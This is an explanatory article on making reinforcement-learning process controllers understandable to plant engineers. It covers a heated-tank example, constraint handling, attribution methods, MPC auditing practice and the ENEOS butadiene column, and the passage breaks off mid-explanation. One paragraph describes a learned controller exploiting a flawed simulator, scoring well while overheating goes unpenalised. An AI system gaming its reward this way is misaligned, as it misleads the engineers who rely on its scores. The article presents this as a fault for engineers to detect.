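# Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Controllers in Process Plants and Industrial Energy Systems

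## What a learned controller does in a plant, and what it means to explain one

Process plants make fuels, plastics, medicines and food by heating, mixing, separating and reacting materials as they flow through vessels and pipes. Industrial energy systems supply factories with steam, hot water and compressed air. In both, automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near their targets by moving valves and changing pump speeds. Most of these controllers follow formulas that an engineer chose and can read.

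Reinforcement learning is another way to produce a controller. A program tries actions, usually on a simulated plant, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually arrives at a rule for choosing actions that score well. A controller that uses a rule found this way is called a learned controller. The rule is often a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands of adjustable numbers. The controller may run the plant well, but nobody can tell from those numbers why it closed a valve at a particular time. An explanation has to give that reason in terms a plant engineer can check.

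### One heated tank

A simple example is a tank that holds 1,000 kg of water. Feed water enters at 20 °C and 1 kg per second, hot water leaves at the same rate, and steam in a coil heats the contents. The equipment downstream needs water at 70 °C. The tank temperature is the controlled variable, 70 °C is its setpoint, and the opening of the steam valve is the manipulated variable. The feed temperature is a disturbance because it affects the tank but nobody in the control room can set it.

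Suppose that a fully open valve supplies enough heat to warm the flow by 100 K, and that the heat is proportional to the opening. Each percentage point of opening then adds 1 K once the tank has settled, so a valve at 50% holds the tank at 70 °C. If the feed warms to 24 °C and the valve doesn't move, the tank drifts slowly towards 74 °C. The tank's time constant (its mass divided by the flow) is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, so it takes 23 minutes to reach 73 °C.

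Suppose also that water above 75 °C spoils the product. This temperature limit is an operating constraint, which the plant must respect regardless of any other objective.

The standard single-loop controller is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It sets the valve from the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement:

u = Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated sum of e) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

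With Kp at 5 points of valve opening per kelvin, a tank 3 K too hot reduces the valve opening by 15 points. The proportional term alone would leave the tank about 0.7 K too warm after the feed change, because it holds the valve below 50% only while there is some error. The integral term keeps growing until the error is gone, and the derivative term damps fast movements. An engineer can find out why the valve moved by checking which of the three terms moved it. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names PID and model predictive control (MPC) as arguably the most popular feedback strategies in chemical processes. MPC repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a plant model.

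Operators see the measurements and set valves through the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers. An interlock backs up the DCS by automatically forcing equipment to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On this tank, the interlock might shut off the steam at 85 °C, regardless of the controller's output.

### Learning the rule by trial and error

Reinforcement learning treats control of the same tank as a sequence of decisions, say one a minute. The state is the information available to the controller at each decision, here the tank temperature, feed temperature and current valve opening. The action is the next valve opening. After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number that in this example is reduced for distance from 70 °C, for steam used and, heavily, for any time above 75 °C. The policy is the function that maps the state to the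 action.

The same action need not always have the same result. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, illustrate this with a simplified reactor in which high coolant flow lowers the temperature with 90% probability and, because of a disturbance, leaves it unchanged with 10%. Training therefore looks for the policy with the best expected total over many runs. That total, the return, discounts later rewards:

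G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and its value matters a good deal for a slow process. At γ = 0.9, a reward 17 minutes away counts for about 17% of an immediate one, so temperatures one time constant ahead have little influence on the policy. At γ = 0.99, the same reward counts for about 84%.

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. In their review, Devarakonda and colleagues cite a game-playing system that trained on roughly 45,000 years of experience in ten months. No plant can provide that much experience, so training nearly always starts on a simulator. Once trained, a policy takes little computation to run. In a batch bioprocess study in the same review, offline training took three hours and the online calculation took 0.002 seconds.

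The action can be a valve opening, but *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that in heating and ventilation it can also be a controller gain, an actuator demand or a setpoint. The choice matters for explanation because when a policy moves the tank's setpoint from 70 to 69 °C, a PID loop still works the valve, and an engineer can read that loop. Bloor and colleagues think the setpoint layer suits reinforcement learning best where engineers already understand the process well, with proven controllers underneath keeping the process stable.

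Reinforcement learning is researched much more than it is used in industry. Rajasekhar, Radhakrishnan and Samsudeen (2025), in *Exploring reinforcement learning in process control*, describe it as increasingly prevalent in industrial processes, biochemical systems and energy management. But *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025), which covers 62 studies selected from 192 records in two large engineering databases, found most applications still confined to simulation. Bloor and colleagues describe one exception, a controller for acidity in open photobioreactors (ponds or channels that grow algae) that began by imitating a PID controller and was then retuned daily on the real process. Building control, a neighbouring field with milder hazards, is not far ahead. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites a review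 in which 11% of the studies had used a controller in a real building.

Part of the reason is the simulation-to-plant gap, the loss of performance when a controller trained on a model runs on real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran stably on a factory heating network but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

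### Limits at every step and limits on average

The deduction for time above 75 °C enforces the operating constraint only loosely. If the deduction is too small, a policy can earn more total reward by saving steam or reaching the setpoint faster, even if it occasionally exceeds the limit. If it is too large, the policy may keep the tank cooler than necessary. Bloor and colleagues note that good penalty weights are hard to find and that no weight guarantees strict compliance.

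A more formal approach, the constrained Markov decision process, takes the limit out of the reward and makes it a separate constraint. Training then maximises the return while keeping the expected total of violations at or below a threshold. Because the constraint applies to the expected total, it allows long violations if they are rare. For example, if the threshold is an average of one minute per day above 75 °C, a policy that stays within the temperature limit for 364 days and then overheats the tank for six hours and five minutes meets it exactly.

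A probabilistic constraint falls between an average limit and an absolute one. It requires the process to be within limits at each step with probability at least 1 − δ. With one decision a minute and δ = 0.001, the constraint still permits an average of 1.44 minutes of violation a day. It becomes a hard constraint, which holds at every step, only when δ = 0.

Bloor and colleagues argue that process plants typically need hard constraints, both during training and in use, while the standard methods mostly satisfy constraints only on average, and only once training has finished. A vessel can rupture even when its mean pressure is acceptable, and a customer will reject a contaminated batch even if the previous forty were clean. Constraints must also hold during training when it continues on real equipment, as it did on the photobioreactors, because every exploratory action then moves a real valve.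 *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) likewise counts quality and safety limits that allow no violation among the main obstacles to ordinary reinforcement learning in chemical processes.

An engineer explaining a learned controller therefore cannot assume that it has learned the 75 °C limit. MPC includes the limit as an explicit constraint in its optimisation problem, whereas a policy trained with penalties reflects it only through their effect on the weights. Training may have taught the policy to back off near the limit, but the engineer has to test whether it does.

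### From "−0.21" to a sentence about steam

Suppose an operator has been holding the tank's steam valve at 50% in manual. The feed has warmed to 24 °C, and the tank has slowly warmed to 73 °C. The operator switches on the learned controller, which closes the valve to 35%. Why did the controller make that change?

A common software tool would give the answer "input 3 contributed −0.21." This is an attribution, a number for how much an input contributed to one output of the policy (Shapley values, which come up again with compressed air, are the best-known kind). An engineer can do almost nothing with it. A more useful answer would be "the steam valve closed to 35% because the feed warmed by 4 K and the tank is 2 K below its high limit." This is close to a domain-aware explanation, which uses plant variables and units and includes the constraint involved and the expected effect on the process.

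Naming the variable and restoring its unit is the easy part, and it already lets an engineer check the explanation. Suppose input 3 is the feed temperature, and the policy's output runs from −1 for a closed valve to +1 for an open one. An attribution of −0.21 to input 3 then means that the feed temperature reduced the valve opening by 10.5 percentage points relative to the tool's baseline, for example the usual feed at 20 °C. An engineer who would not have questioned −0.21 can now object that, by the heat balance, feed that is 4 K warmer needs only 4 points less steam. The other 6.5 points may be a deliberate overcorrection to cool the tank faster, or they may be a fault in training.

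The direction of the effect also needs checking against physics. Warmer feed should require less steam. If the tool had reported that warmer feed opened the valve, the policy or the tool would be wrong, or another variable that moves with the feed would be distorting the result. This check is trivial for a single tank, but it takes process knowledge for a distillation column with dozens of interacting measurements, where the correct sign can change with the operating point.

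With the feed at 24 °C, a valve position of 46% holds the tank at 70 °C, so the move to 35% needs a further explanation. The controller may be bringing the tank back to its setpoint or keeping it clear of the 75 °C limit. If the limit is the reason, raising it to 78 °C, where an engineer can do so safely, would lead to gentler valve movements after retraining, but if the setpoint is the reason, raising the limit would change nothing. An explanation that leaves out the limit hides what plant staff are most likely to be able to change.

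The sentence about steam still lacks a forecast. With the valve at 35%, the tank temperature should fall from 73 to 70 °C in about four minutes, after which the valve should reopen towards 46%. If the valve stayed at 35%, the tank would end up at 59 °C. With those figures the operator can tell a temporary correction from a mistake, and can notice if the temperature does not fall, which might point to a sticking valve. The forecast has to cover the process's time scale, because looking only one step ahead can mislead badly. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies delayed rewards and inverse response, in which the process first moves the wrong way, as the situations where an account of the expected outcome is most valuable. For example, when cold water is added to a boiling steam drum, the level may drop at first, because bubbles collapse, before it rises. An operator who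 saw only the first half-minute would conclude that the controller had made a mistake.

A counterfactual, which compares the forecast with what would have followed from a different action, can make the forecast more informative. If the valve had gone straight to 46%, the tank would still have been half a degree too warm after half an hour, which is a fairly good argument for 35%.

### Why ask for an explanation at all

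The most practical reason to explain a controller is to find faults before commissioning. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) warns that agents in industrial reinforcement learning "might exploit unforeseen aspects of the simulation or reward function". If the simulated thermometer on the tank could read no higher than 75 °C, training would not penalize overheating, and the resulting policy would earn excellent scores despite the fault. An explanation might reveal the fault, because the high limit would never appear among the reasons for closing the valve.

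Operator acceptance comes up more often in the literature. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that people are reluctant to trust an agent when its action contradicts their expectations and comes without a reason, and Devarakonda and colleagues list the black-box character of these policies among the barriers to practical use. This is plausible, since control-room operators who distrust a controller will probably switch it to manual and leave it there. But the evidence falls well short of the claim that explanations solve this problem. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 238 papers in the field, only 55 of which had tested their method on users.

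After an upset, engineers need to know what went wrong so that it does not happen again. Paz Ramos and Busboom describe a policy for a simulated styrene batch reactor that decides at each step whether to inject cold diluent to stop the reaction running away. They add decision trees and Shapley values to make its choices more transparent. If the injection on such a reactor came late, the cause could be the policy, a drifting sensor or a slow valve. Engineers can feed the logged measurements back through the policy and reproduce its decision, provided the plant has kept the exact version that was running. But this replay does not show which input led the policy to wait, or whether it would wait again under slightly different conditions.

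Accountability is a related but separate argument. It seems unreasonable to hold the person who approved the controller or the person on shift responsible for a decision that neither had any way to question.

### The case for relying on limits instead

There is a serious argument that the effort spent explaining learned controllers is misplaced. Operators already depend on equipment whose inner workings they could not describe, because it has been tested and is backed by independent protection. On this view, a learned controller should face the same demands, and if engineers restrict what it can do, test it hard and keep the interlock separate, it matters little whether anyone understands the policy.

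There are ways, at least in research, to keep a learned controller within its constraints without anyone having to interpret its policy. A safety layer checks the action the policy proposes and, if it would violate a constraint, replaces it with the nearest action that would not. Other designs in Devarakonda and colleagues' review fall back on a conventional PID controller when the learned part performs worse, or on a table of safe backup actions. One of them relies on a control invariant set, a region of operation in which some available action always keeps the process inside the region. Finding such a region is nearly trivial for the heated tank, because shutting the steam valve always cools the water. It is much harder for a reactor that produces its own heat. Above a certain temperature, even full cooling cannot remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it, so the safe region ends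 well below the temperature limit.

This argument looks right about preventing harm, because an interlock stops a tank from overheating and an explanation does not. The plant's wider layers of protection also follow the principle that the last defence should not depend on the controller being correct.

This protection leaves two gaps. First, safe regions and safety layers come from a model of the process, so an error in the model can carry over into the protection. Second, the limits cover only the problems that someone anticipated. A policy can stay below 75 °C all year while wasting steam or working the valve so hard that it wears out early. Frequent trips are a problem too, even when every trip is safe. A safety layer also makes explanation harder when it overrides the policy, because the valve position is then no longer the policy's choice, and an account of the policy alone would give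 the wrong reason for it.

### Readable controllers and convincing stories

A post-hoc explanation, such as the attribution of −0.21, is computed after training for a policy that nobody can read directly. A readable controller does not need this step, because people can inspect the policy itself. Saulières lists 54 works whose policies are understandable in themselves, including 12 that use rules, 10 that use decision trees and 4 that use equations.

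The simplest readable controller in a plant is one the staff already know. Devarakonda and colleagues describe a tank experiment in which the policy consisted only of PID parameters, so reinforcement learning chose the gains and the familiar PID formula controlled the tank. It outperformed a commercial auto-tuner, but training took 30 to 50 minutes, compared with about ten for the auto-tuner. A readable form can limit flexibility, since a PID formula cannot express every policy that a neural network can. How much that matters depends on the process, and it probably matters very little for a tank like this one.

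A common compromise is to train a neural network and then fit a decision tree that imitates it. The tree is easy to read, but if the network still controls the valve, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and can be wrong wherever their outputs differ.

An explanation can be judged by its plausibility, meaning whether it agrees with engineering knowledge, and by its faithfulness, meaning whether it correctly describes what the policy computes. Saulières reports a similar pair from the wider literature, fidelity to the model's decision-making and "persuasibility", which concerns user satisfaction. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the tank's policy ignores the feed temperature and reacts only to the tank. "The valve closed because the feed warmed" would still sound right to any engineer, since the feed did warm and closing the valve was the correct response.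 An engineer can test the explanation by keeping the tank reading at 73 °C, changing the feed reading from 24 back to 20 °C, and checking whether the valve command changes. If it does not, the explanation is false about the controller, even though it describes the tank well.

The opposite case, a faithful explanation that sounds absurd, is more valuable to a plant. If the policy opens the steam valve when the feed warms, a faithful explanation will sound absurd, and the engineer can see from it that the policy should not be commissioned. Engineers who judged explanation tools only by how sensible their output sounded would give a low rating to the tool that had found the fault.

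## How plants already audit model predictive control

Controllers puzzled process-plant operators long before anyone proposed running a plant with a neural network. Model predictive control moves many valves and setpoints at once, sometimes because of a limit in another part of the plant or a disturbance that has not yet arrived. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues date an early version to around 1980 (*Model Predictive Control in Industry*), and Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou call it the standard approach to multivariable control with constraints in the process industries (*MPC*). Engineers have had four decades to learn how to check such controllers, and many of their checks would also work on a learned controller.

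### The optimisation problem and the moving horizon

A simple version of the optimisation problem inside MPC is:

minimise Σ [ q × (yₖ − setpoint)² + r × (Δuₖ)² ] over the next N steps, subject to

- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ), starting from the present measurements (the process model)
- u_min ≤ uₖ ≤ u_max (limits on inputs)
- y_min ≤ yₖ ≤ y_max (limits on outputs)
- |Δuₖ| ≤ Δu_max (limit on move size)

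Here x is the state of the process, y the controlled variables, u the manipulated variables and d the measured or forecast disturbances. Δu is the change in u from one step to the next. The weights q and r set the trade-off between smaller errors and gentler moves.

For the heated tank with one-minute steps, the model is a single equation in which the next temperature equals the present temperature plus 0.058 × (feed temperature + valve opening − present temperature). The limits might be 0 to 100% for the valve opening, 75 °C for the water and 10 percentage points of valve movement per minute.

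Suppose the tank is again at 73 °C, with the feed at 24 °C and the valve at 50%. The controller reads the thermometers and solves the problem for the next hour, which gives 60 valve positions. It sends only the first, say 40%, to the valve. The model predicts 72.5 °C a minute later. If the thermometer then reads 72.7 °C, the simplest correction, which Darby and colleagues describe as still widely used, adds the 0.2 K difference to all later predictions. The controller discards the other 59 positions, shifts the hour forward by a minute and solves the problem again. Engineers call this receding-horizon operation.

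Model predictive control acts on predictions, so it can respond while every measurement is still normal. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with a limit of 25 °C. Forecast sunshine would heat it to 28 °C within three steps, so the controller starts cooling now. Someone who sees only the present temperature cannot tell this from a fault.

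In most plants MPC changes the setpoints of PID controllers rather than moving valves directly. It typically does this every 30 seconds to two minutes, while the DCS runs the PID loops about once a second. Industrial packages usually also solve a steady-state problem, called target selection, to find the best operating point within the limits. The controller then solves the dynamic problem above to steer the plant towards that point.

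### A column at its reboiler limit

Target selection is easiest to follow on a small case. A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it at the bottom, in a heat exchanger called the reboiler. Let F be the feed in tonnes per hour, and suppose each tonne earns €10 after the cost of steam. Each tonne needs 2 GJ of reboiler duty, and the reboiler can deliver 160 GJ/h. The pressure drop across the column is 1.5 mbar for each t/h of feed and must stay at or below 150 mbar, since a high pressure drop is a sign of flooding, in which liquid no longer drains down the column. The problem is then:

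maximise 10F, subject to 2F ≤ 160 and 1.5F ≤ 150

The duty limit allows 80 t/h and the pressure-drop limit allows 100 t/h, so F is 80 t/h. Duty is the active constraint, the one that stops the feed from rising further. The pressure drop is 120 mbar, which is 30 mbar below its limit.

One more GJ/h of duty would allow another 0.5 t/h of feed, worth €5 an hour. This marginal value is the constraint's Lagrange or KKT multiplier, which the optimisation software calculates along with the solution. The multiplier for pressure drop is zero because raising that limit would change nothing. The value of a tonne of feed, €10, is the sum of its use of each constraint times that constraint's multiplier: 10 = 2 × 5 + 1.5 × 0.

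An engineer can turn these numbers directly into an explanation: "Feed is holding at 80 t/h because the reboiler is at its limit of 160 GJ/h. Pressure drop is 30 mbar below its limit. Each extra GJ/h of duty would allow 0.5 t/h more feed, worth €5 an hour." Operators on shift can use the first two sentences, and the plant manager can use the third to work out what a cleaner or larger reboiler would earn. At 200 GJ/h the pressure drop reaches its own limit, so reboiler capacity beyond that has no value.

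The active constraint can also change without anyone adjusting the controller. If the column fouls and the pressure drop rises to 2 mbar per t/h, the feed has to fall to 75 t/h even though the reboiler has 10 GJ/h to spare. An operator used to watching the reboiler would see the controller cut production for no apparent reason.

Multipliers can be misleading when a column reaches two limits at once. If the pressure-drop limit were 120 mbar, the original column would reach both limits at exactly 80 t/h. Extra duty alone would then be worth nothing, but the software could still return €5 for it because the multipliers would no longer be unique. Naagarajan and colleagues list this among the ways their explanations can fail. They also note that a limit enforced only through a penalty in the objective has no multiplier of its own.

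### Checking the model

The explanation depends on the accuracy of the figures 2 and 1.5, and engineers get such figures mostly from step tests on the plant. A step test changes an input by a known amount and records how every output responds. On the heated tank, opening the valve from 50 to 53% should eventually raise the temperature by 3 K, with about 1.9 K of that rise in the first 17 minutes. An engineer can read both the gain, 1 K per percentage point of opening, and the time constant from the recorded temperature curve.

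Darby and colleagues recommend a response at least six times as large as the measurement noise, so if the thermometer noise is 0.5 K, the smallest useful step is about 3 points. They also recommend varying the length of the steps from 10% to 125% of the settling time, with an average of about a third of the settling time. For the tank, which settles in a little over an hour, that means steps of 7 to 83 minutes. Testing and fitting the model often take more than half the total project time.

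Newer software makes the step changes while the controller is running. Forbes and colleagues describe a test of about four days at a Saudi Aramco refinery, in which the software moved seven inputs of a catalytic reformer at once. That software ranks each fitted model from 1 to 5, but engineers still compare the new models with the old ones and look for the process change that would explain any difference. Many practitioners prefer a slightly cruder model with only a gain, a delay and a time constant, because people who are not control specialists can judge whether those three numbers are plausible.

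The gains go into a matrix with a row for each controlled variable and a column for each manipulated variable. Engineers check the signs first. If the fitted gain from feed to duty came out as −2 instead of +2, a controller trying to lower a duty of 165 GJ/h would raise the feed and push the duty up further. Then they check the sizes. An extra tonne of feed has to leave the column somewhere, so the gains from feed to the product flows must add up to one. Boder, in *Switching off*, warns that slight flow-meter errors can make a statistical fit break this rule.

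A gain matrix can be dangerous even when each gain in it looks reasonable. Suppose two heaters warm two locations in a furnace. Each percentage point on heater A warms location 1 by 1.00 K and location 2 by 0.90 K, while each percentage point on heater B warms them by 0.90 K and 0.82 K. To warm location 1 by 1 K and leave location 2 unchanged, the calculated move is to raise A by 82 percentage points and lower B by 90. If the last gain is really 0.80, an error that few step tests would catch, the correct move is to lower A by 80 percentage points and raise B by 90.

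The two heaters have nearly the same effect, so the plant has one useful input where the model has two. Engineers look for such pairs with the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest response that input changes of the same overall size can produce. Here it is about 330. Engineers can then fix the ratio of the gains so that the controller treats the heaters as a single input. Darby and colleagues find neither this method nor the automatic alternative completely satisfactory, since checking every combination in a large matrix is slow. *Engineering Technique For Successful Advanced Control Of Plants Using Multi-Variable Controller*, a technical report from the control-system maker Yokogawa, states that a poor choice of variables makes control unstable even when the model fits the process very well.

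### Simulation, commissioning and the operator's screen

Once the model is in place, engineers simulate the combinations of active constraints they expect and check where each manipulated variable settles. For the column, they would run one case with the reboiler at its limit and another with the pressure drop at its limit, and compare both with the hand calculation.

Engineers also tune the size of the controller's moves, largely by trial and error. In a single-loop example from Forbes and colleagues, the penalty on input movement has to change tenfold to have a visible effect, and plausible values range from 10 to 1,000. A hard limit on move size is easier to check because it is in plant units. With a limit of 10 percentage points a minute, the controller can't close a tank's steam valve from 50% open in less than five minutes, even if its model is wrong.

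Commissioning commonly starts in advisory mode, in which the controller calculates moves but does not send them to the plant. Engineers and operators compare those moves with what they would have done themselves, then close the loop, often a few variables at a time. The learned controller at ENEOS Materials followed a similar staged approach. Darby and colleagues estimate that the whole phase takes two to three weeks, with 50 to 70% of the effort spent on models. This is too short to see every situation, since some constraints become active only in summer or winter. The company also needs its own staff to answer operators who later ask why the controller is doing something.

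Forbes and colleagues give an example of a correct control move that looks wrong. A paper machine dries the sheet with steam in two sections, and the controller has to hold the moisture at two points. A disturbance makes the sheet too wet at both, and the steam pressure in the later section reaches its upper limit. Two separate PID loops would bring the first moisture back to its setpoint and leave the second too high. MPC over-dries the sheet at the first point to bring the second closer to target. This looks like an overreaction to an operator who is used to single loops and doesn't know that one steam pressure is at its limit. Forbes and colleagues therefore advise plants to highlight active limits on the operator's screen and show where the controller expects each variable to go.

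In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied how operators work with model predictive controllers and designed a decision-support display for them. The idea of explaining an optimising controller to the people who supervise it therefore began in screen design more than twenty years ago.

### How often operators switch it off, and why

The usual measure of whether operators accept a controller is the share of time it is in service. *Best practices improve control system performance*, published in Oil & Gas Journal about two decades ago, cites averages of 86% from a Shell survey and 77% from a study of ethylene plants. At 77%, a controller is off for about 84 days a year. The article also estimates that 65% of applications fail within about three years, but it gives no data for this, and its author was an executive at Matrikon, which sold monitoring software.

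Time in service can also overstate a controller's value, because, as Dhaliwal points out in *Making APC Work*, a controller can be online and deliver little benefit. Boder was called to a refinery's catalytic cracking unit where the overall optimiser had been off for a long while, and found that operators had gradually narrowed the limits on nearly every variable until the controllers had no freedom left. On the column, an operator who restricts the feed to between 74 and 76 t/h costs the plant €40 an hour while the controller still counts as in service. The multipliers would show this immediately, because the active constraint would be the operator's own feed limit, at €10 per tonne.

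The reasons operators intervene are much less certain. Forbes and colleagues write that an operator may turn MPC off whenever its actions make no sense, possibly for the rest of the shift. They also describe the opposite failure, in which the operator hands over all responsibility and then blames the controller for every problem. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, add the case of an upstream operator whose controller is responding to downstream variables. But many of the reasons on Boder's list have nothing to do with understanding, such as a constraint that the designers left out, a model that no longer fits the process, or optimisation towards the wrong limit. In those cases the operator is right to switch the controller off, and a better explanation would only help them do it sooner. According to *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced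 Process Control Implementations*, plants also sometimes disable the controller because the timing of an incident leads them to blame it unfairly.

No breakdown by cause seems to exist. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control*, note that few studies have tried to measure operators' difficulties with MPC, and they built a simulated plant for such studies. The best evidence that understanding matters comes from Saudi Aramco, which maintains more than 100 of these controllers at 20 facilities. Its engineers report clearly better use where operators attend basic training and talk regularly with engineers. This is only suggestive, because a well-run site would probably have both good training and well-maintained controllers.

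The model needs maintenance because changes in the plant over time, even a fouled heat exchanger, can make it wrong. Forbes and colleagues describe a system in which site staff check time in service and saturated variables daily or weekly, specialists review the models monthly or quarterly, and managers see use and financial results a few times a year. Dhaliwal finds that these controllers sometimes have no formal management of change, the plant's procedure for reviewing modifications.

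Plants were even warier of controllers without a readable model. *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, by Kano and Ogawa, reports a 2009 survey in which 15 of 19 respondents did not use neural-network control at all and the other four used it only sometimes. Kano and Ogawa write that engineers and operators vaguely distrusted self-tuning control, which adjusts its own parameters, as a black box. They also give more practical reasons, such as the lack of easy-to-use tools.

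### Explainable AI applied to MPC

MPC already comes with a model, limits and multipliers, but operators may still need explainable AI to understand it. *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology* (Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan, 2024) starts from the view that MPC is itself a black box to most operators.

Their process is a simulated 1 m³ stirred tank reactor in which substance A turns into B and gives off heat. A linear MPC holds the remaining concentration of A at its setpoint by changing the jacket coolant's temperature. It also receives measurements of two disturbances, the feed's concentration and temperature. The researchers simulated the controller through many disturbances, recorded its moves and trained machine-learning models, including a neural network, to imitate them. They then applied KernelSHAP to the neural network. This method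 replaces different combinations of inputs with values from normal operation, records how the output changes and divides the change among the inputs.

The test was a ramp increase in the feed concentration. Before the ramp, all attributions were zero. During it, the feed concentration received a large negative attribution and the reactor concentration a smaller negative one. The reactor concentration's attribution faded to zero once the reactor was back at its setpoint, but the feed concentration's stayed constant because the coolant had to remain colder for as long as the feed was richer. The signs make physical sense, since a richer feed releases more heat. The plot could also help an operator understand why the coolant temperature never returned to its old value.

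The feed temperature received zero attribution throughout, from which the paper concludes that it had no impact on the coolant temperature. That is true of this episode, because the feed temperature never left its normal value. But an operator could easily think that MPC ignores the feed temperature, when the controller does use it. Any attribution measured against a baseline can be misread in this way.

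The study is narrower than its title suggests. It covers one manipulated variable and one disturbance, the explanation includes no constraints, and no operator saw the results. The explanation also describes the imitator rather than the MPC. A follow-up that shares two authors with this study, *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024), acknowledges that training an imitator may lose critical information and proposes applying the method directly to the controller.

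Naagarajan and colleagues instead build on what MPC already contains. Their method checks the multipliers for an active constraint, then solves the problem again without the action to see whether a limit would be broken. It adds a diagram of physical cause and effect and a statistical search for delayed effects in past data. A language model only writes up the result. In one example, a greenhouse turned on its heating at 05:30. LIME, a common attribution tool, attributed this to the cold inside and outside. The new method's explanation was that without heating the temperature would reach 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the minimum of 18 °C.

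On an automatic score from 0 to 1 for agreement with causes that people had identified, the method reached 0.478 for the greenhouse, against 0.311 for LIME. The margin was much smaller on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, at 0.406 against 0.356. Leaving out the multipliers lowered the score there by only 0.015. The method reportedly reaches about 0.88 after two to three days of calibration for a particular application, so the score may depend heavily on the threshold at which a multiplier counts as active. Experts were lukewarm, rating the explanations 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness, and they agreed poorly with one another. Tests with working operators are still to come. Access to the optimisation problem evidently makes a better explanation possible, but someone still has to extract it.

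### What carries over to a neural policy

Most of the checks need only a controller's inputs and outputs, so engineers can apply them to a neural policy with little change. They can simulate the policy's response to a step in any disturbance, run it through the expected constraint scenarios, limit its moves to 10 points a minute, try it in advisory mode and record its time in service.

For a policy network, the gain review has two parts, one for the training simulator and one for the policy itself. An MPC's gain matrix describes the plant. A policy network has no such matrix, and the nearest counterpart is the simulator used to train it, which engineers can step-test and compare with the real plant. A gain with the wrong sign in the simulator would do as much damage as one in an MPC model, and would be harder to notice after training. The policy's own gains are how far each action changes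 when one measurement changes slightly, and training software can calculate them exactly. For the heated tank's feed temperature, where the heat balance calls for −1 point of valve opening per kelvin, a gain of +1 would be a clear fault and a gain of −3 would need an explanation. These gains hold only near the operating point where the engineer calculated them, and a network's gains can differ widely from one operating point to another.

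Active constraints and their marginal values do not carry over to a learned controller. Suppose one runs the column at 78 t/h. The duty is then 156 GJ/h and no limit is active, so the plant earns €20 an hour less than it would at 80 t/h. The policy may keep a sensible margin because training penalised violations heavily, or it may have stopped improving before it reached 80 t/h. An engineer cannot tell which from the network's output. Solving the small optimisation problem separately would show that the plant would earn €5 from each extra GJ/h at the limit. That is true of the column, but it would be a plausible yet unfaithful explanation of why the policy runs the column at 78 t/h.

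If the duty limit is one of the policy's inputs, the engineer can test directly whether raising it from 160 to 161 GJ/h increases the feed by about 0.5 t/h. If the limit entered only through the penalty during training, the engineer has to retrain the policy with the new limit to find out. The method of Naagarajan and colleagues does not help here, because it needs explicit access to the objective and constraints, and they leave controllers trained by model-free reinforcement learning to future work.

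## The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials purifies it by distillation at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a learned controller has set two valves on one column since 2022. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until it sold the business to ENEOS in April of that year. Yokogawa supplied the controller, which uses an algorithm it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST). Few learned controllers have run real process equipment for so long, and the companies have described, at least in outline, how engineers checked this one before using it.

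Nearly all the public information comes from those companies. The fullest account of the checks is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored. It reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a production-technology manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's user conference.

### Two valves and a liquid level

Butadiene boils at almost the same temperature as the hydrocarbons it comes mixed with, so small upsets in the column can spoil the product. To save steam, the plant heats the column with as much waste heat as it can. More heat boils away more liquid, so changing the heat also changes the liquid level, and a fluctuating level harms purity. Rain or snow can suddenly cool the column and upset the balance.

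Operators responded by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC), the industry's term for MPC and similar methods. Sakura's team looked for a task that still took frequent manual work, had a clear objective and useful data, and significantly affected quality and energy use. They did not want to replace PID or APC where these already worked.

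The companies have not published the failed attempts, so an outside engineer can't tell whether MPC was unable to control the column or only needed a better model.

### Learning from thirty trials

The algorithm's full name is factorial kernel dynamic policy programming, or FKDPP. Dynamic policy programming is the core of it. Many reinforcement-learning methods switch straight to whichever action currently looks best. After only a few trials those estimates are often wrong, and the policy can lurch from one bad rule to another. Dynamic policy programming goes only part of the way at each update. In its standard form:

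new probability of action a ∝ old probability of a × exp(η × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, and η sets how much one update can change the policy. Suppose a policy picks each of five valve moves with 20% probability, and the estimated return of one move is now 1 unit higher than that of the others. With η at 0.5, that move's probability rises to 29%. If its estimate was high only by chance, the next trials can still correct it.

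The kernel supplies values of Q for situations that never came up in training. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two situations are. The program estimates Q as a weighted sum of these scores:

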